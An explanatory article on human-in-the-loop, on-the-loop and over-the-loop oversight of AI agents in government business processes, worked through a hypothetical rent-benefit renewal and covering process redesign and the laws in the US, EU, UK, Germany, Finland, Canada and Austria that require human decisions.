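# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI agents in government business processes

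## What do human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop mean in an agency's process?

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight are two ways for people to keep control of automated work. With a human in the loop, software prepares an action and a person approves it before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the software acts without approval while a person monitors it and can stop or reverse its actions. Engineers and military planners developed these ideas for undersea machines and weapons. Government agencies now face the same choice in office work because they are starting to give AI agents tasks such as requesting documents, checking eligibility and drafting decisions.

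### Processes, loops and agents

A business process is the series of steps an agency follows to turn a request, a record or an event into an outcome. "Business" here means the agency's work, not commerce, so issuing a passport and inspecting a trucking company are both business processes.

In a hypothetical example, low-income households receive a benefit that helps pay their rent, and they must renew it once a year. The agency gathers each household's records (payslips, the lease, a list of who lives in the home), matches them against other agencies' data, such as wage records, and determines whether the household is still eligible. It then either renews the benefit or ends it. Ending it is an adverse decision, the general term for a decision that denies, reduces, ends or penalizes.

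A loop is a repeating cycle of taking in information, deciding, acting and seeing the result. The renewal contains several. While gathering records, the software checks the file, finds no payslip for March, sends the household a request and reads the reply. If the household uploads February's payslip by mistake, the cycle runs again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) draws the loop as a chain from data to model to agent to action, and then to new data. An agency can easily overlook that last link. A household that loses its benefit through an error this year may appear in next year's file as one that failed to qualify.

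An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task over several steps and acts through other systems, whereas a chatbot only produces text. The same model can power either, depending on what the agency connects it to. The FedScoop commentary *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* puts a system that summarizes a policy memo or drafts an email in one category of risk, and a system that holds credentials, changes records or initiates transactions in another. In the renewal, software that drafts a termination letter for an official to send is an assistant, but it becomes an agent if the agency gives it access to the mail and payment systems.

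Darapaneni and colleagues also insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Estimating that a household earns too much for a benefit is a prediction, and proposing to end the benefit is a recommendation. A person or a system then makes the decision, and stopping the payment is the execution. An agency can place a person between any two of these steps.

Agencies automated parts of their work long before they had AI agents. This older automation follows fixed rules, such as sending a standard reminder if the payslip field is blank or flagging the file if income exceeds the limit. According to Xu (2026) in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, such systems use fixed algorithms and produce predictable output, while an AI system's output is probabilistic and depends on context, and its behavior may change over time.

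Suppose a household without payslips sends a photograph of a handwritten letter from an employer. A script that expects a payslip rejects the upload, along with every other such letter. An agent can read the letter and either accept it as proof of income or write back with a question. But it may also treat two nearly identical letters differently, and nobody can list beforehand everything it might do with the next one. An official can check much of a script's behavior in advance by reading its rules, but for an agent, more of the checking has to happen while it works or afterwards.

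Scripts are still risky, because a wrong rule harms every household it applies to. An agency can use both scripts and agents in the same process. For example, computing eligibility is mostly arithmetic on a legal formula, so an agent can pass the figures to a script and get the answer back.

### Three questions that separate the arrangements

The loop labels describe where a person stands in relation to an action. Three questions are enough to tell them apart.

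| Arrangement | Does the action wait for a person? | Can the person stop or undo it in time? | Does the person see single cases or totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Single cases, before the action |
| Human on the loop | No | Yes, by stopping or reversing it | Single cases, as they run |
| Human over the loop | No | Seldom for a single case; the person can change goals and limits for later ones | Totals |
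| Human out of the loop | No | No | Neither, in the ordinary course |

An approval step is a point in a process where work waits for someone's consent. An agency can check whether a process has one by asking what happens when the official is off sick. If cases pile up, a human is in the loop, and if they go through anyway, the human is at most on the loop. In a common borderline design, the agency holds each action for two days and then lets it proceed unless someone objects. By the same test, this is on-the-loop supervision, however attentive the official is, because silence counts as consent.

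Whether an official can intervene "in time" depends on the action as well as on the official. If an agent asks a household for a payslip it has already sent, an official can withdraw the request the next day with little harm done. If the rent money doesn't arrive on the first of the month, the landlord may charge a late fee or begin an eviction, and restoring the payment on the tenth does not cancel either. An official with a stop button is therefore on the loop only for actions whose harm arrives more slowly than she can react. She is out of the loop for faster ones, even if overseeing them is part of her job. A right of appeal does not change this, because the household has to start the appeal, usually after the damage is done.

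### Where the terms come from, and why they conflict

The idea of supervising a partly autonomous machine comes from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It focused on supervisory control, in which a machine acts alone for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. In an experimental MIT system from the same years, an operator could enter the commands for taking a nut off a bolt, let the computer run them, and take control by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

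Sheridan and Verplank's report is now best known for its ten-level scale of automation, which runs from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it. Human-in-the-loop becomes human-on-the-loop between level five, where the computer acts if the person approves, and level six, where it acts unless the person stops it in time. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) raised early doubts about the supervisor's job, describing operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

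Much of the present vocabulary for this distinction comes indirectly from weapons policy. In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which defined three types of system. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A human-supervised weapon lets operators monitor it and halt an engagement. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these types to human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop, respectively.

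This match is an interpretation, however. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's critics were already using the loop labels. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), published the same month as the directive, sorted robotic weapons into in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop types, and Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the directive used different terms for related technology.

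The military case also shows why anyone would give up approval. In an earlier version of the directive, the Department of Defense allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but not to select people as targets. Such attacks are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. An agency with a backlog makes a similar but milder argument for not having a person approve each action.

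European policy on civilian AI kept two of the labels and replaced the third. An independent group set up by the European Commission published its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* lists the group's three approaches to oversight as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. A person in command oversees the system as a whole and decides whether and when to use it.

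"Over the loop" is the least settled of the labels because it appears in neither the military set nor the European one. The closest term is "in command", but the two are not equivalent, because a person over the loop can set limits and read monthly totals without having the authority to switch the system off. Readers of a policy that uses the phrase have to work out from the details what the person can see and stop.

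The better-known labels are not much more reliable:

- FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* explains a human in the loop as a team member who controls whether an AI tool "starts or stops an action". Control over starting is approval, while control over stopping is supervision, so the definition covers both arrangements.

- Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the human in the loop as someone who supervises a system's processes. On the three questions, that person could just as well be on the loop.

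- Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, go furthest. For them "human in the loop" means that the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. Where a person keeps the final decision and the software only assists, they follow other researchers in speaking of "AI in the loop". Approval gates and passive monitoring both fall under their human-in-the-loop heading, as different types of interaction.

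Even a product's label can mislead people about how it is overseen. The defense company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The drone could act under supervision, but its users reportedly run it with approval. An agency can likewise require approval for an AI agent that could act under supervision, or merely supervise one that was meant to need approval, without changing the software.

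Because the terms are used loosely, public disagreements are hard to interpret. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that view from a US Department of Agriculture official, while *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports a customs official's insistence that a human must always be in the loop. If the customs official means that someone must always be watching, the two officials may disagree less than they seem to.

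### The benefit renewal under each arrangement

Suppose first that the rent-benefit agency keeps a human in the loop at every step. The agent drafts the request for the March payslip, and an official approves sending it. The agent proposes that a wage record belongs to the household, and the official confirms the match. She then confirms the eligibility calculation and signs the decision to renew or end the benefit. Each household needs at least four approvals, so an agency with 50,000 households on the benefit would need at least 200,000 approvals a year. No case moves forward without her approval, so even households whose circumstances have not changed must wait for her.

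If the same official is on the loop, the agent carries out all these steps by itself while she watches the open cases on a screen. On the 20th of the month, it ends a household's benefit, with the next payment due on the first. She notices that the wage record belongs to another person with the same name and restores the benefit before the payment date. This works only because the process left her eleven days to act and she opened that case among the many that were running.

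With a human over the loop, the head of the unit sets the agent's limits beforehand. For example, the agent may send a household no more than two document requests, and may not end a benefit where income is within five percent of the threshold. She then reads a monthly report. If the share of renewals that end in termination has risen from 6 percent to 9 percent, she can tighten the limits or order a review, but she can't tell from the report which household the agent confused with a namesake.

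When a human is out of the loop, nobody is assigned to review either the cases or the report, so the household discovers the error when its rent money does not arrive.

An agency can choose a different arrangement for each step of a process. It might let the agent request documents with an official on the loop, since the official can easily withdraw a mistaken request. Data matching could run the same way, with escalation, meaning that the agent hands a case to a person under a rule the agency has set beforehand, such as when the names match but the dates of birth do not. A script could compute eligibility and the agent could renew benefits with a human over the loop, supported by sampling review, in which officials check a selected share of completed cases to find errors and estimate how common they are. Only decisions to end a benefit would then wait for approval.

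The FedScoop commentary supports this kind of division. It describes three levels of authority: systems that only advise, agents that take reversible actions within tight bounds, and agents whose actions have legal, financial, security or operational consequences. Cheng and Cheng would also bring in a person when the model's confidence falls below a set threshold or a case looks unlike those it has handled before. A renewal might therefore run unattended for most households but stop for approval when the lease is in an unfamiliar format.

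Mixing the two forms of oversight can weaken human approval. The official who approves ending a benefit relies on a wage match that an earlier step produced without anyone's approval. If her screen shows only "income above limit", she is approving a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, and the agency can still truthfully report that a human was in the loop. Even if she sees the evidence, she may accept the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

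Requiring an official's approval can limit the volume of work. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the US Department of Transportation, told a conference that a human who stays in the loop will always be the limiting factor, FedScoop reported. An official who only supervises, however, may not notice the harm until the household has missed its rent.

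## Why redesign a process before automating it?

The rent-benefit agency would need at least 200,000 approvals a year to keep an official in the loop at every step. It could hire more officials, let the agent act without approval, or check which steps are necessary for a renewal. An agent carries out the steps an agency gives it, whether or not they still serve a purpose. If the agency automates the process without redesigning it, it builds the needless steps into software and has to pay someone to oversee them.

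### What automation preserves

In *Reengineering Work: Don't Automate, Obliterate*, Hammer (1990) made the best-known case for redesigning first. He argued that American companies were using computers to speed up old procedures, which he called "paving the cow paths". Many of those procedures dated from when information was hard to move. Departments collected the same facts several times, and managers checked clerks' work because they assumed clerks knew too little to decide for themselves.

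His main example is Ford's accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people in North America in the early 1980s. Before paying a supplier, the department had to match 14 data items across the purchase order, the receiving record and the invoice. Staff spent most of their time on cases where the three documents differed. Ford expected better procedures and new computer systems to cut the staff by about 20 percent. Then its managers learned that Mazda, a smaller company, did the same job with five people.

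Ford responded by changing its rule to pay when it received the goods, and it asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. A clerk at the loading dock compared each delivery with an order in a shared database, and the computer matched three items and prepared the check. Hammer reports that Ford cut the staff by 75 percent where it introduced the new process.

An organization in Ford's position today might give the mismatches to an AI agent, which could compare the documents and write to the supplier much faster than a clerk. Hammer considered helping clerks investigate more efficiently, the equivalent for his time, but thought it better to prevent the mismatches. Eliminating the invoice removes the need for an agent to investigate these mismatches and for an official to supervise that work.

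The same reasoning applies to approvals. Hammer asks whether a manager's signature on a purchase request is a control or a decision, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500, or none. Suppose a supervisor in the rent-benefit office has always initialed each income calculation because clerks used to do the sums by hand. If the agency automates the process unchanged, she will keep initialing the calculations, even though a script now does the arithmetic and rarely gets it wrong. Checking the sums won't help her catch a more likely error, a wage record that belongs to someone else with the same name.

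Agencies can make this worse by choosing what to automate according to the labor it saves. Dave Erickson of the software vendor Elastic, interviewed by MeriTalk in 2026, suggested comparing the human toil an agent removes with the cost of building and maintaining it. A tedious step that nobody needs would score well on that measure. Erickson also advised agencies to work out how a workflow should operate, and what people should do in it, before deciding what to automate. An agency that did this before comparing toil with cost would catch the needless step.

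Hammer's evidence is weaker than his writing suggests. He was a consultant in the field, he chose successful cases, and he had no comparison group of companies that automated without redesigning. His examples also come from businesses, which can leave someone else to resolve a mismatch. When Ford's dock clerks found no order for a delivery, they sent the goods back, and the supplier could correct the mistake and ship them again. If the rent-benefit agency ended the benefit of every household whose records failed to match, its process would be just as simple, but eligible families would lose their rent money.

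### What US rules require

The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 requires the head of each federal agency to analyze the agency's missions and revise its processes "as appropriate before making significant investments in information technology". The wording is still in the U.S. Code, at section 11313 of title 40.

In October of that year the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tied the duty to funding. *Funding Information Systems Investments*, a memorandum by OMB's director (Raines, 1996), set eight criteria for major information systems. The third was that a system should support work processes that the agency had simplified or otherwise redesigned. The memorandum created a general presumption that OMB would recommend money only for systems that met the criteria. Agencies with projects already under way could ask to spend funds on redesigning the work.

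GAO, the audit agency of Congress, then published a guide for its auditors, the *Business Process Reengineering Assessment Guide* (1997). It interprets the Act as requiring that process redesign drive technology purchases, rather than the reverse. The guide is advisory and describes itself as a general framework rather than a compliance checklist. It also says that smaller improvements are sometimes better, for example when a process is basically sound.

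OMB rescinded the Raines memorandum in 2000 and moved its content into Circular A-130, the government's general policy on managing information, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2000). The circular's later version, OMB's *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), tells agencies to rethink and restructure "the way work is performed" before investing in new information systems. OMB's public list, *Circulars*, shows no newer version. The part of the Code that contains the Clinger-Cohen duty is also still in use, since OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) cites neighboring sections.

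The Department of Defense has a similar duty for its larger business systems under a separate statute. Its guidance page *Business Process Reengineering* says the department no longer treats redesign as a standalone effort and is building it into the normal process for specifying and buying systems.

These rules give agencies a lot of discretion. The words "as appropriate" allow an agency to conclude that its process needs no revision, and the statutory duty begins only with a significant investment. According to the Federal Register notice, some agencies asked OMB in 2000 for a dollar threshold for a "major" system, but OMB declined and left the judgment to each agency. An agency that switches on an AI agent inside software it already licenses might therefore decide that it has made no significant investment, even if the AI agent changes how the agency handles every case. The circular's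 wording is broader but refers to new systems, so the agency could argue that it has only added a feature to an old one.

### The sequence, applied to the benefit renewal

GAO's questions fit a sequence of seven stages, though GAO does not prescribe a rigid order. A team that discovers a mistake from an earlier stage can go back and repeat part of the sequence.

| Stage | What it produces | What sends the team back |
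|---|---|---|
| Map the work as staff do it | A list of steps, with the time, cost and volume of each | Staff do not recognize their own work in the map |
| Find the legal source of each step | A citation, or a blank, beside every step | A law requires something that is missing from the map |
| Remove steps without a source | A shorter process | Errors rise in a trial that leaves a step out |
| Simplify and standardize | One written rule for each routine situation | Staff keep having to make exceptions |
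| Fix the data | Records that the agency can match reliably | The data cannot support a simplification the team has made |
| Give each remaining decision an owner | A named official for every decision | The official lacks the authority or the information to decide |
| Automate | An agent or script with set limits | Results are worse than those of the old process |

The first stage matters because an office's manual rarely describes everything its staff do. GAO wants the people who do the work to validate the map, though it also warns teams not to get bogged down in elaborate analysis. Suppose the rent-benefit manual lists seven steps for a renewal. The team sits with the caseworkers and learns that they also print every uploaded payslip, retype the income into a second system and keep a private spreadsheet of households that tend to get mixed up in the wage records. The printing and retyping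 are waste, but the spreadsheet prevents wrongful terminations, and an agent built from the manual would not have it.

Next the team checks whether each step comes from a statute, a regulation or the agency's own policy. GAO points out that an agency may have the authority to change what looks like a regulatory barrier, though people often believe the rule leaves them no choice. If the agency wrote the regulation, it may be able to amend it, although that requires rulemaking and consultation.

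The four approvals from the fully supervised renewal could turn out as follows:

- No rule requires an official to approve requests for documents. The office began doing so when it typed and mailed each letter, and the approval is a habit.

- The agency's own policy requires an official to confirm each wage match, so the agency can change it.

- A regulation sets the formula for eligibility, but nothing requires anyone to sign the calculation.

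- A regulation requires an official to decide before a benefit ends. It contains no such requirement for renewing one.

In this invented case, the law requires only the fourth approval, and only for renewals that end in termination. If 6 percent of renewals do, about 3,000 of the 200,000 approvals are legally required. A real program could have many more, because the law on when a person must decide varies between programs.

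The remaining 197,000 are candidates for removal, but a step without a legal source may still be useful. To check, the team can count how often each approval changed the outcome. If the supervisor initialed 50,000 calculations last year and corrected four, the agency loses little by dropping the initials. If officials rejected 900 wage matches, the agency should keep that check until something else catches the same errors. The count can mislead if the approver wasn't looking closely, so the team should also recheck a sample of what she approved. Some steps will turn out to have no use. Hammer describes an insurer whose regional offices regularly sent reports to headquarters, where staff filed them without ever using them.

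Simplifying a process can remove steps that would otherwise need oversight. Hammer's last principle is to capture information once, at its source. If wage records already establish the income of 30,000 households, the agency can stop asking those households for payslips. They no longer have to answer a letter or risk missing its deadline, and the agency needs neither an agent to send the request nor an official to approve it. For the other 20,000, the team writes down what counts as proof of income and how long a household has to reply. This standard could still allow more than one kind of proof, such as a payslip or an employer's letter.

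This only works if the wage records are good enough, so the team has to check them before it relies on the new design. Matching on date of birth as well as name would distinguish most people who share a name, and the caseworkers' spreadsheet could become a field in the system. But if employers' reports reach the agency three months late, the records won't show who has recently lost or found a job. The team would then have to restore the payslip request for some households.

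Many offices divide a case among several people, so they can easily overlook the need to give each remaining decision an owner. GAO observes that often nobody is responsible for the performance of a whole process, and wants agencies to name a process owner. Hammer's example is the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, where an application could pass through 30 steps, five departments and 19 people. Processing typically took 5 to 25 days, mostly spent passing information between departments. The company gave each application to one case manager, who could consult a specialist on hard cases but kept control of them. Average processing time then fell to between 2 and 5 days.

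In the rent-benefit office, the official who decides to end a benefit should likewise see the wage match, the household's documents and the calculation together. An official also has to be responsible for the matching rule, and should know that she is. If the agency lets software accept a match on name and date of birth, she has in effect made that decision for thousands of households at once.

The agency automates the process only after redesigning it. The map gives it a baseline for comparing the new process with the old one on more than speed. GAO recommends a mix of measures that covers efficiency, output and outcome. For the renewal, these could be the cost per case, the number of renewals completed and the share of eligible households that keep their benefit. An agent can lower the cost per case and complete more renewals while a smaller share of eligible households keep their benefit.

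### Does redesign work in government?

Government's record is more mixed than Ford's, and one celebrated success shows why the choice of measure matters. Government Executive's *BPR Breakdown?* (1997) quotes a federal reform program as saying that, over 18 months in the 1990s, the Social Security Administration almost doubled the number of calls it could answer without hiring more staff. The article also reports that the agency had moved 2,300 employees from other tasks to handle calls. The figure for calls doesn't account for the work lost on those other tasks.

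Other agencies struggled to start or to finish. According to Government Executive, top managers at the Environmental Protection Agency got stuck debating what its core processes were and who would own them, and the agency never attempted a full redesign. The Department of Agriculture hired consultants to draw a process map so that its team could stop arguing about terminology. The leader of a Customs Service redesign that affected half the workforce said the agency had underestimated the necessary work and communication tenfold, even though employees and their union wanted the change. Some agencies were slow to approve a finished design, and opponents used the delay to undo it. Others used redesign as a cover for cutting staff, which gave employees good reason to resist it.

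This is a serious objection to redesigning an entire agency before it automates anything. It has less force against a review of one benefit's renewal process, since smaller projects avoid many of the disputes about boundaries and ownership, as Government Executive also notes. A team that spends a few weeks finding out which steps have a legal basis risks much less than the Customs Service did. Skipping the review also carries a risk, since GAO calls the belief that new technology alone will improve processes a root cause of bad investments. But neither source compares similar projects with and without redesign, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

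Legislation limits what a redesign team can change. Some programs also depend on people outside the agency. For example, state employees did much of the work on federal disability claims, which made it harder for Social Security to redesign that process. In such cases the review may remove few steps, but the agency will still learn which approvals it has to keep. It needs to know this before it gives an AI agent authority to act.

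Hammer did not have to consider AI agents, which can handle untidy input. This ability weakens the case for standardizing every document before automating a process, but it doesn't remove needless steps. Ford's clerks could handle an untidy process too, but it took up most of their time. An agent would work faster, but a household would still have to answer a request for a payslip that the agency didn't need. Untidy rules also make the agent harder to supervise. If three offices follow different unwritten rules about what counts as proof of income, an official who sees the agent reject a letter can't tell whether the rejection was an error.

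Mapping also has limits, especially outside routine casework. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) draws on Canter's experience as a staff officer at the Pentagon and elsewhere in national security. It divides staff work into five stages (requirement, assignment, analysis, deliverable and implementation) so that agencies can decide what to automate. Canter notes that some requirements arrive verbally or only partly formed. A detailed map of such work would be outdated almost immediately. He still wants agencies to analyze the work first, because too little automation leaves archaic processes in place and too much breaks the chain of human accountability. Canter argues from experience, and Erickson's interview contains no before-and-after figures either. Such advice on AI agents in government is still easier to find than measured results.

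The lack of measurements is a reason to run pilots, because they can reveal problems that no map would show. Hammer thought redesign could not proceed in small, cautious steps and called it "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result". Federal policy was more cautious. Raines wanted agencies to test pilots or prototypes before production and to build systems in short phases, each useful even if the next was never built. GAO considers pilots usually necessary but warns that only full implementation reveals every problem. For a benefit that pays people's rent, the cautious approach is surely right, because a failed experiment on 500 households does less harm than one on 50,000.

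A pilot of the old process, however, mainly tests whether the agent can perform the existing steps. To learn whether a step is needed, the agency has to try leaving it out. The rent-benefit agency could keep requesting payslips from one group of households and rely on wage records for a similar group, then have officials recheck both sets of decisions. If relying on wage records leads to no more wrongful terminations or mistaken renewals, the agency can stop requesting payslips from households like these.

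## When does the law require a person to decide?

The rent-benefit team had to keep one approval, because an invented regulation required an official to decide before a benefit ends. Real legal rules on this question are of four kinds:

- Some restrict decisions that software makes alone.

- Some let software decide wherever an official would have no choice about the outcome.

- Some require more human involvement when a decision could do more harm.

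- Some reserve a task for officials, however good the software is.

Several of these can apply to the same decision, so an agency that satisfies one rule still has to check the others.

### Restrictions on solely automated decisions

The best-known restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Ending a rent benefit clearly qualifies. Renewing one also has a legal effect, though few households would object to an automated renewal.

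Article 22 has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law authorizes the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency has no contract with the household, and a household that needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. The agency will therefore usually need legislation authorizing the decision before it can automate it.

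That legislation does not have to provide every household with a human reviewer. Article 22, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, guarantees human intervention for decisions based on contract or consent, but lets the legislature choose the safeguards for decisions authorized by law. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* accordingly tells the public that safeguards "may include" human intervention.

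Lawyers have disputed whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that each person must invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, point out that the answer has far-reaching consequences for public authorities. An agency without an authorizing law would breach a ban with its first automated decision, but if Article 22 is only a right, the agency could continue until someone objected. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, report that the EU's Court of Justice has since treated such decisions as prohibited in principle, in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa.

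The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with a looser rule that took effect on 5 February 2026. Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) says the new rule permits solely automated decisions with safeguards, unless they involve special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

The new Articles 22A to 22D in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organization that makes a significant decision this way must tell the person affected about it and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. In the UK, therefore, human involvement may come only after the software has decided, and only if the person affected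 asks for it.

The exception for special category data could matter a great deal to a benefits agency because it covers decisions based "entirely or partly" on such data. If a disability raises a household's rent allowance, the agency can't use software alone to decide the case unless it has explicit consent or meets a two-part legal test. The law must require or authorize the decision (or a contract must make it necessary), and there must be a substantial public interest in using the data. The agency could therefore be allowed to rely on the same software alone for some households but not for others.

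### Permission where the official has no choice

Under some laws, whether a person must decide depends on how much judgment the decision needs. Suppose the rent-benefit regulation requires the agency to end the benefit if income exceeds the limit. Once the official has established the household's income, she has no choice to make, so the decision is rule-bound. If the regulation also allows her to continue payments for three months in cases of hardship, she has discretion, because two officials could lawfully reach different answers on the same facts.

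Section 35a, added to Germany's Administrative Procedure Act in 2017, relies on this distinction. Under the German text in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". That margin is the latitude courts give an authority in judging whether someone meets an open-ended standard, for example when an examiner decides whether a candidate performed well enough to pass.

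A rule-bound decision can still be hard to automate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a legal test that depends on a "prevailing public interest". A court can fully review the authority's answer, so the authority has no discretion, but no formula will produce that answer. Conversely, when an official has discretion on paper but only one lawful option in practice, German scholars think automation may be permissible.

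Authorities have made little use of section 35a. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name only two practical examples, broadcasting-fee notices and vehicle registration. German tax law and social welfare law are more flexible. They allow full automation unless a case gives officials a reason to handle it themselves. Tax offices also pick some cases at random for a manual check. A German rent benefit would probably fall under the social welfare rules.

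German law also requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider relevant facts a person has supplied, even if the automatic process would miss them. If a household explains in a letter that the wage record belongs to someone else with the same name, the agency must take the letter into account. A decision automated without the necessary legal basis is unlawful but usually not void, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, so the household would still have to challenge it. The decision may be void if the law required discretion and the authority let software decide.

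The German federal government plans to revise the Act and aims to put a bill before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, according to its progress report (Bundesregierung, 2026). An agency relying on section 35a should check whether the bill changes it.

Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023 (Finlex, *Administrative law*, 2003), allows an authority to decide a matter automatically if no part of it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law.

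This allows officials and software to divide the work. If a household submits a handwritten letter from an employer, an official can decide whether it proves the household's income. Software can then apply the formula and issue the decision without another approval.

The Finnish Act also requires that anyone who receives an automated decision be able to request a free review of every part of it. As a rule, a person must decide that request. The authority need not offer this review if it has granted the recipient's claim and the decision concerns nobody else. It must always disclose that the decision was automated.

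Finnish Customs issued about 3.76 million decisions in 2022, before the new rules, and resolved 96 percent of them automatically. Its software generally issues only approvals. If Customs does not accept a declaration, it hears the customer and an official issues the decision. The exception is a declaration that lapses because the customer did nothing before the deadline. Software can cancel it, and the customer can submit a new one. Customs is stricter than the 2023 rules require, since they would allow automatic refusals with a right to free review.

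Neither Finnish Customs nor Traficom, the country's transport agency, uses learning AI for these decisions. The Finnish model suits a script better than an AI agent, because an agent that interprets an unfamiliar document is doing something close to the case-by-case consideration that the Act leaves to officials. An agent can still prepare work for an official. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), software drafts some decisions and an officer verifies and finalizes them, which the office does not count as automated decision-making under the Act.

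### More human involvement for greater impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making starts from the likely effect of a decision, because the distinction between rules and discretion doesn't reflect how much is at stake. A family can lose its home because of a wrong calculation that involved no discretion, while a discretionary choice about an appointment date may hardly matter.

The Treasury Board, which sets management policy for Canada's federal departments, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. A department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts its system at one of four levels. These range from Level I, for effects that are slight, brief and reversible, to Level IV, for effects that are very serious and irreversible. Under the 2019 text, software could make decisions at Levels I and II without direct human involvement,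 but a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

These levels give departments a reason to separate their systems. If one system both renews and ends rent benefits, the risk of eviction may push the whole system to Level III, and an official would have to decide even routine renewals. A department could instead build and separately assess a system that can only renew benefits. That would be sensible unless the system refers every household it doesn't renew to an official with a recommendation to end the benefit, because it would then in practice be deciding who loses it.

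The EU's AI Act also ties its duties to risk, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. An official on the loop could satisfy this in some circumstances. But for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, the Act requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

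The AI Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An AI agent in a European rent-benefit office would probably be covered. The EU has postponed the start of the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. A simple script that only follows rules written by people would generally fall outside the Act's definition of AI, but the GDPR would still apply to it.

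US federal policy also depends on impact, since OMB memorandum M-25-21 sets extra requirements for what it calls high-impact AI.

### Tasks reserved for officials

Some laws specify who must do a task. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food, is federally funded but run by the states. Federal law requires the state staff who certify households as eligible to be employed under merit-system standards. These civil service rules base hiring on competence and protect employees from political pressure. The US Department of Agriculture interprets the requirement to mean that these employees must conduct the interviews and make the final eligibility decisions.

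The requirement is much older than AI agents, and it limits how much of the work states can hand to contractors. It applies whether or not the decision is favorable. A state worker has to recertify a household when its eligibility period runs out, so software can't complete even an easy renewal. An agent could still gather documents and calculate income for the worker, but the requirement doesn't ensure that the worker looks closely at what the agent prepared.

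The version of New York's LOADinG Act that the legislature passed in 2024 barred state agencies from using automated decision-making systems for public benefits, or where the system would materially affect someone's rights or welfare, unless a person continued to meaningfully review its operation. It also protected state employees from losing their duties to such systems. The legislature reworked the Act in early 2025, with more emphasis on disclosure and an inventory of AI systems, so summaries of the 2024 text may overstate the duty of human review.

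Austria has had the broadest requirement of this kind. Its general law on administrative procedure requires a person to approve each decision. Explanatory notes published by the Austrian Parliament conclude that this rules out full automation, because the law requires an act of official will in each individual case. A government bill would create an exception for fully automated written decisions.

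The digital rights group epicenter.works objects in its *Beilage Offener Brief* that the bill would let senior authorities choose by ordinance which fields to automate, and that no statute would exclude areas that are sensitive for fundamental rights. The objection has some force. In Germany, the requirement for a specific legal provision is meant to keep that choice with the legislature. If an Austrian ministry could make the choice itself, the body under pressure to clear a backlog would also decide where human approval was unnecessary.

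### Why the constitution matters

In the United States, an agency can violate the Constitution by automating a decision even when a statute allows it. The Constitution bars the government from taking away a person's property without due process of law, meaning fair procedures. The Supreme Court applied this principle to welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

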